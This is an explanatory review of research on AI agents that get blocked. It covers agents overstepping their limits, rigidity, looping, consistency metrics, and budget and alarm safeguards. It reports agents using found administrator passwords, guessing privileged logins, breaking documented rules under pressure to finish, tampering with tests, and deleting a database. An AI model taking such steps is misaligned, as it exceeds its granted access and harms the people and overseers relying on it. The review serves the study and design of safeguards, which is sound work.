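*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reports on 4,032 trials in which agents with restricted access worked on databases that contained an administrator's password. The agent saw the password in 106 trials (2.6%) and used it in 24 of those (23%), or 0.6% of all trials. If better agents searched more thoroughly and found the password ten times as often, but were just as likely to use it once they found it, the overall rate would rise to about 6%.

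Twenty of the 24 uses came from one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the other four from Gemma-4-12B, so the 23% may not apply to other models. In another task, the agents never saw the password, and none used it in 288 trials. In 127 of those trials, the agent guessed the name of a more powerful identity and tried to log in with it, but the database rejected every attempt.

A study that recorded only completed violations would count those 127 trials as safe. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that few studies separate attempts that a barrier stopped from attempts that it let through, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent held back or the barrier stopped it. One way to find out is to remove the barrier. When *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* did this and gave the agents neutral instructions, they crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs.

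### When an agent finds no alternative

Many blocked agents have the opposite problem and can't find even a permitted way round. Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, built 830 questions that an agent could answer by calling functions from a library of 4,450. Each question had at least two solutions that shared no functions. In the test, the first relevant function the agent called stopped working, and the error message told it to try a different one. These are the shares of questions answered correctly with and without the failure:

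| Model | No failure | First function fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

Every model lost more than a third of its correct answers. Larger models scored higher overall, but the failure hurt them too.

Search was the most common problem. In 53% to 66% of wrong answers, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. Qwen 2.5 lost little accuracy when it saw only the three functions it needed. These agents often tried to change course but couldn't find the alternative among thousands of options.

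The models also differed in when they gave up. When only irrelevant functions were available, Llama 3.3 often stopped early, while Qwen 2.5 generally failed to recognise that the question was impossible. Wang, Hager and colleagues would not call it an improvement if Qwen had broken into the database to find an answer. Their test gave the models no way to do this, so it can't show whether a model that keeps going would also overstep its limits.

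All of these models are old now, but *When Tools Fail* (2026), a later test of replanning, still finds that agents often don't notice when a tool has gone wrong. It also finds that doing well on ordinary tasks doesn't necessarily mean an agent can replan.

Current agents cope better with restrictions but still perform worse under them. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve agents on 89 tasks in a computer terminal, first with full access and then with restricted network access, mostly read-only files and no administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered them through errors. All twelve solved fewer tasks and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points and its cost per task rose by 167%, while Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its cost rose by 21%.

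Some of that loss was unavoidable because seven of the 89 tasks (7.9%) had become impossible under the restrictions. Those tasks could account for all of Grok's loss, if it had been solving them before, but not all of Sonnet's. Another 32 tasks could no longer be solved the standard way but had a permitted alternative that worked. Most of the extra failures came from agents that ran out of time or submitted a wrong solution, and few came from agents that stopped early.

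### Whether flexibility and overreach are one disposition

One explanation is that getting stuck and overreaching both depend on a single disposition to keep looking for another way. Agents with too little of it get stuck, like those that couldn't replace a broken function. Agents with a lot of it finish more tasks but also try to use the colleague's password. If this is right, developers can't reduce overreach without making their agents more rigid.

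#### The case for a single disposition

The best evidence of blocked agents leaving the expected path comes from an experiment that changed only how hard the harness pushed an agent to finish. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used three tasks in which a documented rule made the user's instruction impossible to carry out. In one, the agent had to shrink a store of records below a size limit, but the store was still too big after the agent had deleted everything it was allowed to, and the remaining records were under a legal hold.

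Across four models, agents broke rules in 58.3% of runs when pushed to finish the task, up from 29.2% without the push. The push consisted of an instruction not to leave the task unfinished and a harness that prompted the agent to keep going, up to six times, whenever it tried to stop early. One commercial model broke rules in 27.1% of runs with the push and in none without it. The push also improved results on a separate test of ability. Training may have a similar effect if it rewards only finished tasks.

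But the three tasks had no permitted solution, so agents could finish only by breaking a rule. Under the same pressure, the file agent might add up the invoices instead of breaking a rule. The experiment shows that pressure to finish leads agents to break rules when they have no other way to finish, but it didn't test how the pressure affects agents that do have one.

Violations also fell when a simulated user kept asking the agent to justify its last action, even though the push stayed in place. In the three open models, the rate was 68.8% when the agent worked alone and 41.7% when the user asked for reasons. A user who said "I trust you" made little difference, with a rate of 65.3%. Asking for reasons did not lower the agents' scores on the test of ability.

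With no user present, just telling the agent to write down the basis for each decision reduced rule violations from 51.4% to 35.4% in a group of three models. The effect varied greatly, and one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, kept the notes in every run but broke the rules exactly as often as before.

#### The case for separate permission

How an agent's limits are stated affects whether it oversteps them, so persistence alone doesn't explain overreach. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested five models in ten kinds of work, changing only the statement of the agent's limits while keeping the task, the pressure to finish, the tools and the opportunity to overstep the same. With a degraded version of the limits, agents crossed the boundary in 62% of 250 runs. With the original version, none did, although they could still carry out the forbidden action.

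This suggests that compressing the record carries another risk besides loops from omitted failed searches. If the summary leaves out a prohibition, the agent may violate it.

A clear boundary doesn't always work so well. In Lee and colleagues' tasks, agents broke documented rules, and at Hugging Face the agents knew they were out of bounds. *The Missing Boundary* therefore shows that agents can respect a limit while they keep pursuing a goal, but not that they reliably will.

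#### Both measured in the same models

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured ability and restraint in the same eight models. It used 30 security tasks in which the obvious approach fails and only one particular action leads to the goal. The models attempted each task several times with no restrictions, to see whether they could find that action, and several times with instructions that ruled it out.

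In one task, the agent has to find out whether an ordinary help desk account can read a restricted ticket, which it can do only by assigning the ticket to itself. When the instructions forbade reassigning the ticket, some agents worked out how to do it but stopped before doing so.

The models completed between 12.2% and 81.1% of the unrestricted attempts and stayed within bounds in between 34.4% and 86.7% of the restricted ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ability and 35.6 points higher on restraint. If a single disposition governed both, one would expect the more capable model to overstep more. Caldwell and colleagues regard their results for individual models as provisional, and the model that judged the runs sometimes reported violations that had not occurred.

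The repair tasks of Chen, Zhao and colleagues also show that a more persistent agent is not always more likely to overreach. When only outside help could restore progress, GPT-5.6 Sol always stopped by itself, while Kimi K2.5 ran until the harness stopped it in more than 80% of its runs. Yet Sol made unsafe requests slightly more often, in 4.1% of runs compared with 3.3% for Kimi. The researchers counted a request as unsafe if the agent guessed a password, tried to read protected credentials or tampered with the tests.

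After the evidence was clear, GPT-5.6 Terra and its sibling Sol each made about 10 or 11 more calls, but Terra made unsafe requests in only about 0.4% of runs. The two were the best of the eight models at ordinary repairs, so neither ability nor persistence explains why their rates of unsafe requests differed.

Within a run, the two are more closely connected. Every unsafe request that Chen, Zhao and colleagues detected came after the agent had enough evidence to know it was stuck, so an agent that stops sooner has less time to make one. When the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a person, and told the agents when to use it, the share of runs that hit a limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe requests after the agent had that evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%.

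This had little effect on tasks without a fault, where every model's success rate changed by less than four percentage points in either direction. However, Terra became somewhat too quick to hand over. In nine runs, it gave up on a temporary fault that would have cleared if it had tried again.

The same pattern appears across versions of Claude. Mythos 5.2 used outside resources far less often than Mythos 5.1, and Mozilla engineers found it roughly twice as good at detecting flaws in their software. Greater skill evidently doesn't have to bring more overreach, though the model's suspicion that it is being tested makes the size of the improvement uncertain.

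These comparisons are evidence against the idea that a single disposition determines both flexibility and overreach. They don't show whether teaching an agent to find more permitted alternatives would also make it take more forbidden ones. In *ScopeBench* the only way to succeed is forbidden, while in *Hell or High Water* the alternative is always allowed. None of these studies gives the same blocked agent both a permitted and a forbidden alternative and counts which one it takes. For the file agent, such a test would make the invoices and the colleague's password equally easy to find.

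## Whether a rigid agent is a predictable one

"Predictable" can mean that an agent does the same thing whenever it gets the same task, that an observer can tell in advance what it will do, or that the user can count on getting the result. An agent that keeps repeating a failed search may seem easier to supervise than one that might use a colleague's password, but whether it is more predictable depends on the meaning.

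Suppose that whenever someone asks for the March total, the file agent searches "reports" until it reaches its step limit. After a run or two, anyone can predict the next one, but the user never gets the total. A better agent might search the folders in a different order each time and always find the file, so the user can rely on the result even though nobody can predict the agent's next call. Another agent might find the file in nineteen runs and loop in the twentieth. Its next step is obvious once it is looping, but few people would have predicted the loop.

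### Doing the same thing again

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured whether agents get the same outcome when they repeat a task. If an agent solves task $t$ in a share $\hat{p}_t$ of its runs, its consistency over $T$ tasks is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

A task contributes 1 to the score if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. Two agents that both succeed in 60% of their runs can therefore score very differently. An agent that always solves the same 60% of the tasks scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance on every task scores $0.2^2 = 0.04$ over many runs. With only five runs per task, the number that Rabanser and colleagues used, the score tends to be too high. A task that the agent has a 50% chance of solving contributes 0.2 on average instead of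 0.

An agent that fails every task also gets a perfect consistency score. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the same warning about its own measure. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), for example, where agents try to rebuild circuits from experiments on their pins, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max each scored similarly in both runs only because both scores were close to zero.

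Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer service and general research tasks. Every model's outcomes varied between runs, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Even greedy decoding isn't perfectly repeatable on a real server. Tiny rounding differences, which can depend on what else the server is processing, sometimes change which token has the highest score, and one different token changes the context for everything that follows.

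The agents used much the same mix of actions from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Rabanser and colleagues point out that rigidly following one sequence may make an agent easier to audit but less able to adapt.

### Succeeding every time

A company that handles thousands of refunds needs an agent that gets the same kind of request right every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent solves a task in all of $k$ runs, averaged over tasks. If $p$ is the agent's chance of solving a given task, then

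$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[p^k\right]$$

Their retail test had 115 tasks in which an agent served a simulated customer who wanted, say, to exchange a lamp. A program then checked whether the shop's database was in the right state. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved 61% of the tasks in a single run, but when each task was run eight times, it solved only about 25% of them every time.

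If GPT-4o had the same chance on every task and the runs were independent, it would have solved $0.61^8$, or about 2%, of them in all eight runs. The real figure is about twelve times as high, so the failures must cluster on particular tasks. An agent that always solved a quarter of the tasks and had a 48% chance on each of the others would produce both the 61% average and the actual eight-run figure. Someone who knew which tasks the agent always solved could predict those results with confidence, but would do little better than guess on the rest.

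Newer models still show a large gap. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 runs of each:

| Model | Solved in one run, on average | Solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points in success rate on a single run and by 30 points in the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, including about 11% that it solved every time. On the other 78%, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, with an average success rate of about 52%.

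Many published scores come from one run per task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) checked 180 recorded successes on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer terminal tasks. In 68 cases, the same agent failed the task in at least one of five runs. This happened with 21 of the 43 successes by Claude Fable 5.1, a much newer model than GPT-4o.

Five runs may not be enough to measure an agent's stability either. On another benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6's results varied between passing, partly passing and failing on 25.3% of 87 tasks. When Sediqin and colleagues ran 50 of those tasks another five times, the results varied on 23 of them (46%), while they would have expected about 13.

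### Foreseeing a failure

Loops are rare in some deployed agents, which makes their onset hard to predict. For Meta's coding agents, always predicting that a run won't loop would be right about 95% of the time but would miss every loop. A model's internal activity can give some warning, but with many false alarms.

An agent could also warn the user itself. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after a task how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that its answer was correct. They then checked whether the agent was well calibrated, meaning that its average confidence matched its success rate, and whether it discriminated well, meaning that it was more confident when it had succeeded than when it had failed.

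Suppose the file agent solves 70 of 100 tasks and reports 70% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but the user still can't tell which 30 answers are wrong.

Calibration has clearly improved in recent models. Discrimination has not improved noticeably on the research tasks, and it got worse in some of the latest models. It has generally improved in customer service, but most models' confidence still didn't help identify failures there. The only exceptions were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, whose confidence helped modestly. The agents gave their confidence after finishing, so these results show how well an agent recognises a failure, which is easier than foreseeing one.

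### How success changes with task length

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested whether agents become less reliable on longer tasks. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need. Ten models, all with publicly available parameters, attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. These are the average success rates in the simpler harness:

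| Time a person would need | Success in a single run |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. Average scores in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while those in document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The scale runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for partly finished tasks. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, so human working time is a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to make a mistake.

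Khanal and colleagues define reliability as success in every repeated run, but the table gives the success rate for a single run. It shows that agents fail more often on longer tasks, not that their results vary more from one attempt to the next.

Khanal and colleagues' measure of variation doesn't settle this either. It divides the variance in success rates across the longer tasks by the variance across the shorter ones. The four strongest models had ratios of 2.37 to 2.60, while the others had 1.26 or less. They conclude that a high ratio is a sign of capability.

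Most of this pattern follows from the average success rates. If an agent either always solves or always fails each task, and its average success rate is $m$, the variance across tasks is $m(1-m)$. This is largest when $m$ is one half. MiniMax M2.5's average fell from 93.9% on the shorter tasks to 83.2% on the longer ones, which gives a ratio of

$$\frac{0.832 \times 0.168}{0.939 \times 0.061} \approx 2.4$$

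The reported ratio is 2.60. For Qwen3 32B, whose average fell from 72.7% to 48.8%, the same calculation gives 1.26, which matches the reported figure. The ratio also compares different tasks, so it can't show whether an agent would repeat its behavior on the same task.

### A breakdown detector that misses loops

Khanal and colleagues also conclude that stronger models break down more often. On the longest tasks, their detector flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but at most 4% of any other model's. These two models also scored highest on those tasks by partial credit. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try ambitious strategies, which sometimes get out of control.

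The detector measures the variety of tool names in the agent's last five calls by the entropy $H$ of the tools' shares of those calls. It reports a breakdown when $H$ is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five calls earlier.

Suppose the file agent searches "reports" five times in a row. The search tool's share of the calls is 1, so $H = -1 \times \log_2 1 = 0$, and the detector does not raise an alert however long the loop lasts. The same is true if the agent tries a new spelling each time, because the detector does not take the search terms into account. If the agent alternates between two tools over five calls, $H$ is only 0.97 bits.

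Now suppose the agent finds the right folder. It lists the files in "archive", reads two of them, runs a short program to add up the figures and writes the total to a new file. One tool has a share of 0.4 and three have a share of 0.2 each:

$$H = -0.4\log_2 0.4 - 3 \times 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 1.92$$

If its previous five calls were less varied, the detector reports a breakdown just as the agent finishes the job.

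Five calls to three different tools have an entropy of at most 1.52 bits, so the threshold in effect flags any five calls that use four or more different tools. Khanal and colleagues say that a strong model's breakdown included repeated calls to one tool with slightly different arguments. That behaviour lowers the entropy, so their detector would miss it.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) treats the order in which an agent calls its tools and the arguments it passes to them as separate aspects of its behaviour. The detector uses neither. To recognise a loop, it would need at least the arguments, and preferably the results too.

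The harness also stopped any run in which the agent made the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps, so the most obvious loops ended early regardless of what the detector measured. Khanal and colleagues set the threshold using 1,590 runs on short tasks and have not yet checked the alarms against runs that people have labelled as breakdowns. Their figures show that two strong models switched to a wide mix of tools more often, but provide little evidence that those models broke down more often.

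### Running a vending machine

An earlier experiment, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), found breakdowns that are obvious from the records. An agent ran a simulated vending machine. It started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, ordered goods by email and had a second agent stock the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged $2,218 in cash and goods, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, and its worst run ended with $369. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, ended with $844.

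The failures often began with the same mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that day the agent assumed the goods had arrived. It asked the second agent to stock the machine and got an error. Waiting until later in the day would have solved the problem.

What happened next varied widely. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed, saw that the $2 fee continued, and reported it to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini stopped calling its tools properly. It wrote that it was moving on to the next day without making the tool call to do so, and repeated this for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. After the first dozen of these messages, the rest were easy to predict. But o3-mini made money in its other four runs, so there was little reason to expect this failure beforehand.

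An agent could recover even from a long breakdown. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed and gave no useful response for hundreds of messages. It then inferred from the date on an old delivery email that the goods had arrived after its attempt to stock the machine, and it went back to selling.

Backlund and Petersson considered whether the agents failed because their memory was full. Each agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could also save notes. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its history reached this limit, while those of the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see 60,000 tokens did worse than those that could see 10,000.

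The researchers also found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped. The gaps for Sonnet and Haiku are better evidence that something other than a full memory triggered the breakdowns, because the low correlation depends on one unusual model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without it, the correlation is about 0.81. Even that wouldn't show that a full memory caused the failures, since a model that writes less per simulated day would tend to reach both points later.

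Later models do much better on average. *CEO-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into an average of about $5,700 over five runs of Vending-Bench 2, a longer version of the test, with each run simulating a year. The two versions differ, so the amounts aren't directly comparable, and the average doesn't show how much the runs varied.

Results still varied widely between runs in *MerchantBench* (2026), where eight newer models ran a simulated online shop for a year. In one harness, DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed fairly active throughout, while Claude Opus 4.8 went from 46 active product listings to eight. Claude may not have got stuck, since a shop can have good reasons to sell fewer products.

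It can be just as hard to judge a run from its early results. In *CEO-Bench*, a simulation of running a company, Claude Fable 5 started one run with $1 million and had spent more than a third of it by day 30 on customers, product development and capacity. The run finished with $12.6 million, so an observer who stopped it on day 30 because of the losses would have ended the model's best run.

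## Limits, alarms and the point at which a person steps in

An operator who can't tell early how a run will end has to decide in advance how much to risk on it. The simplest safeguard is a fixed limit on steps, time or money that ends the run whatever the model does.

In *AI makes mistakes, too*, the journalist Albergotti (2026) describes asking Codex to revive an ambitious project. The agent got into a loop, reviewing the same data over and over. It was running on a computer that Albergotti could reach only remotely and wasn't checking while travelling in Europe. The account automatically bought another $5 of credit whenever it ran out, on some days more than 20 times. The bill came to almost $500.

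### Why later steps cost more

When a harness resends the whole history, as the one in Codex does, each step costs more than the last. SC Media reports an example from OWASP, a community that publishes security guidance for software developers, in which a turn costs about $0.001 at the start of a session and about $0.50 by turn 100.

An agent that reads documents could easily produce these figures. Suppose its first context has 1,000 tokens, each turn adds 5,000 more, and the model costs $1 per million tokens of input. Leaving out the cost of the text that the model writes, turn $k$ costs

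$$c_k = \frac{1000 + 5000(k-1)}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

dollars. Providers usually charge less for text that the model has recently processed, so the last column of this table assumes a discount of 90% on everything the agent has sent before:

| Turn | Cost of this turn | Total so far | Total so far with discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.001 | $0.001 | $0.001 |
| 25 | $0.12 | $1.53 | $0.26 |
| 50 | $0.25 | $6.18 | $0.84 |
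| 100 | $0.50 | $24.85 | $2.93 |

A loop therefore costs more the later it starts. Without the discount, the last ten turns cost $4.74, about as much as the first 44 together.

The discount makes the run much cheaper, but re-reading old text still accounts for 83% of the discounted total. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that re-reading was also the largest cost in every phase of Claude Sonnet 4.5's work on 500 software problems, even with the discount. In one run they followed step by step, the cost of re-reading rose steadily, but the most expensive steps were those that brought in new material, such as opening files or running tests.

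### What each safeguard catches

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit | An agent that never stops calling the model | A few very expensive steps |
| Time limit | An agent waiting for a reply that never comes | A fast loop that spends the money in minutes |
| Money budget | High spending, whatever the cause | A cheap action that does damage |
| Alarm for repeated calls | The same call made again and again | An agent that varies its wording |
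| Progress check | An agent that tries new things but gets no closer | A failure that looks like progress |
| Handover to a person | An obstacle that the agent has no right to remove | An agent that doesn't notice it is stuck |

Deployed systems usually combine several of these limits, because the number of steps is a poor measure of what a run costs. *Async-RBench* (2026), a test of agents that delegate work to sub-agents, counts each response from the model as one step, however many tools it calls. It allows the main agent 100 responses and each sub-agent 40, and adds an emergency cutoff of 5 million tokens shared by all the agents.

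How fast a limit acts can matter as much as its size. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relays a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. An accounting agent kept trying to correct a corrupted ledger entry and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. That is over four calls a second, so a daily spending report would have come much too late. Churchill's account is second-hand and appears on a company blog, so the details may not be exact.

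A token limit doesn't cap the resources an agent commits in the outside world. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the internal budget, mainly the tokens an agent uses, from the external budget, such as the money and warehouse space its decisions commit. An agent that buys stock can place a ruinous order with a few hundred tokens, so the harness has to limit purchases separately. Purchase limits don't help with actions that cost no money. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds, and no ordinary limit on steps, time or money would have stopped it.

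### Checking the budget before the call

A budget can fail because of when the harness checks it. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, gave agents a task that made them keep retrying, with a cap of $0.0054, and compared several ways to enforce the cap. The step limits built into three popular frameworks let the agents exceed it, by as much as 1,395% with one provider. Khan found developers relying on step limits to control spending, although they aren't designed for that.

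Programs that added up the actual cost did better, but they checked the total only after each call, so they always let through one call that went over the cap. Khan's own program never exceeded the cap. It estimates the most the next call could cost, sets that amount aside, and refuses the call if too little money is left.

The cap was so low that even the worst overshoot came to only a few cents. With a budget of $50, one extra call would rarely matter. Parallel agents are a more serious problem, because each may check the budget before the others have reported their spending. Khan gave three sub-agents a shared budget of 60 units, where each call cost 23. Each saw enough left for a call, so together they spent 69. This happened in all 30 trials. It never happened when the program let only one agent at a time check the budget and reserve its share.

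Setting money aside can also stop an agent too early. In a test with 40 tasks and a $0.05 cap, Khan's program completed 22 tasks for about $0.040 and refused the other 18. The remaining cent would have paid for about five more, but the program's estimates were more than five times the real cost. Estimates are less reliable for reasoning models because providers may charge for hidden reasoning that the usual output limit doesn't cover.

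Developers can get most of the benefit without Khan's program. With a single agent, a four-line counter using the same estimates also stayed within the cap every time. The evidence for checking before the call is better than for most safeguards, but the check only guarantees a maximum bill.

### How often runs get out of hand

In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten most serious security risks for applications built on language models. Unbounded consumption, in which an application lacks proper limits on the resources it uses, rose from tenth to sixth. The ranking mostly reflects what practitioners worry about, since a community vote counted for about 75% of it and data from 7,714 recorded incidents for the other 25%, according to Cyber Security News.

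The data security company Forcepoint demonstrated one such risk with a research assistant that looked up a topic in a source an attacker had manipulated. Every answer listed more "related topics" to investigate. Without limits, the agent made 500 calls at a simulated cost of $10. A second agent had a call budget, a limit on how deep it could follow a topic, and a circuit breaker, which ends the run when tasks multiply too fast. It made one call at a simulated cost of $0.02.

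These numbers follow largely from how Forcepoint set up the demonstration. It fixed the price at $0.02 per call and stopped the unlimited agent at 500 calls, for a total of $10. The lookup tool was also simulated, and Forcepoint told SC Media that it had not yet seen such an attack in the real world. The demonstration shows that limits can stop an agent from following an endless list, but not which of the three safeguards is needed. Stopping after one lookup would also probably prevent a research assistant from doing much research.

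Costs can get out of control without an attacker, as TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* points out in its report on Forcepoint's work. In a survey published in November, Cognizant (2026) found that 97% of organisations had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity. For 36%, this had a material effect on budgets or operations. Loop breakers, which automatically stop an agent that is repeating itself, were the least common safeguard in the survey, and only 32% of organisations had them.

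Cognizant's article on the survey ends with a link to a product that the company says makes AI costs visible and predictable. It surveyed 250 senior managers responsible for controlling technology spending, all at firms with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The 97% figure is also less alarming than it sounds, because a single session was enough for an organisation to count. If one session in 1,000 exceeded expectations, a company that ran 3,500 sessions would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one ($1 - 0.999^{3500} \approx 0.97$). The figure for material effects is more informative. The published results don't compare companies with and without loop breakers, so they are no evidence that the breakers save money.

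Khan's collection of incidents comes from a source with less commercial interest, though Khan uses it to argue for a free program. It contains 63 confirmed budget overruns that users reported between 2023 and 2026 in the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. One user lost about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got stuck repeatedly compressing its context. In a wider set of 110 reports, which includes requests for missing budget features, retry loops were the largest group, with 27. A second person who sorted the reports agreed only moderately with Khan's grouping, so that number is approximate.

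Khan had searched for projects with this kind of problem, so the collection shows that overruns keep happening but not how common they are. In a second sample of 20 projects, chosen by popularity, 12 had possible cases. Khan also notes that no overrun in the collection was prevented before a user had paid for it, but users were unlikely to report one that was prevented.

### When a limit ends useful work

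A tight limit also stops agents that would have succeeded. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could package a model's abilities in a cheaper form, with a budget of 5 million tokens per run. Many runs used it up. When the harness let those runs continue, some produced much better results, but most still fell short of what the underlying model could do directly. Other agents failed with plenty of tokens left. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite submitted an incomplete file and declared the task finished with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused.

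An operator can't set a limit by looking at one typical run. Bai and colleagues had eight models work on each software problem four times. On average, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as much. Asking the agent to estimate its token use beforehand didn't help much, because all the models underestimated it.

However, the extra spending did little to improve accuracy, which rose slightly from the cheapest run of a problem to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents more often viewed and edited the same files again. An operator with enough past runs can therefore look up the cost or step count of the successful ones and set the limit above nearly all of them. If 99% of successes took fewer than 60 steps, a limit of 60 would lose about 1% of them and still cut off the longest failures.

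A check on progress could end a hopeless run before it reaches the limit. Lin and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs of five models. At each step, they asked the model how much budget it still needed, or whether the task had become impossible. The models' answers were too optimistic. In runs that later failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

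Even so, the occasional early warning was useful. Ending each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most but also wrongly answered "impossible" most often, in 6.6% of the checks on runs that later succeeded. Claude Opus 4.7 saved the least and was wrong in 2.2%. These figures don't subtract the tokens used to ask the question, and there were hardly any savings in a search task with very short runs.

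If an alarm is false, pausing a run wastes less than ending it, because a person can let the agent continue. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a commercial product from the security company Portal26 that slows agents down as they approach their budget and can pause or stop those that exceed it.

Legitimate polling needs a different solution, because a higher limit only makes it more expensive. Suppose an agent with 100,000 tokens of history checks an hour-long download every minute. At $1 per million tokens, each check costs about 10 cents, and the hour costs about $6. If the agent doubles the wait after each check, from one minute to two, four and so on, it needs only six checks and spends about 60 cents. Better still, the harness can monitor the download and call the model when the file is ready, so the agent makes no repeated calls that could set off an alarm.

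### "Try something else" or "stop and report"

Once an alarm goes off, the harness has to send the agent its next instruction. If the instruction is to try something else, the file agent may add up the March invoices, or it may open the budget with a colleague's password. If the instruction is to stop and report, a person has to read the report and respond.

The better choice depends on how these costs compare. Let $h$ be the cost of a handover in staff time. If stuck agents have to try something else, a share $s$ of them find a permitted solution and need no handover, but a share $u$ take an unsanctioned step that costs $L$ on average. The instruction saves money only if

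$$s\,h > u\,L$$

Suppose a handover costs $10 and half of the stuck agents would find a permitted solution if told to keep trying. If an unsanctioned step costs $10,000 on average, telling them to keep trying is worthwhile only if fewer than one stuck agent in 2,000 takes such a step. If limited access reduces the average damage to $100, the threshold is one in 20. Restricting an agent's access therefore prevents damage and also makes it affordable to let the agent keep trying.

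In the repair tasks of Chen, Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol made unsafe requests in 4.1% of runs. That rate is far above the first threshold and slightly below the second, though many unsafe requests, such as a wrong password guess, do no damage.

Telling an agent to stop and report has better evidence behind it than the other instructions researchers have tested, although an agent that hands over every problem isn't much use. In the same repair tasks, the handover tool made unsafe requests rarer. Pressure to finish led agents to break more rules in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

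When an agent should hand over to a person can depend on the type of obstacle. After a timeout or a server overload, it should retry a few times, waiting longer each time. If the system refuses access, retrying won't change the agent's permissions, so it should look for an alternative within them and then ask a person. Even when it isn't stuck, it should ask before using a credential it wasn't given for the task or deleting something it can't restore. A program outside the model has to enforce this last rule, because an agent may not recognise that it is overstepping.

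Handing a run to a person at every alarm would overwhelm staff. If one in twenty runs gets stuck in a loop, only about one in seven alarms from Duan, Pang and colleagues' best early-warning detector is correct. A company with 1,000 agent runs a day would get about 266 alarms, which would take 22 hours of work a day at five minutes each. A detector that looks for exact repeats misses more loops, but its alarms are easier to trust, so it is a better trigger for a handover.

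A report is only useful if the person can act on it quickly. The file agent should say that it found the budget in "archive", that it wasn't allowed to open the file, and that it needs either permission to read it or someone to send the total. The harness should also save the run's state so that it can continue from there. Some frameworks handle this poorly when an agent reaches its limit. Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's toolkit for building agents as saying of this situation, "We don't have anything amazing here right now."

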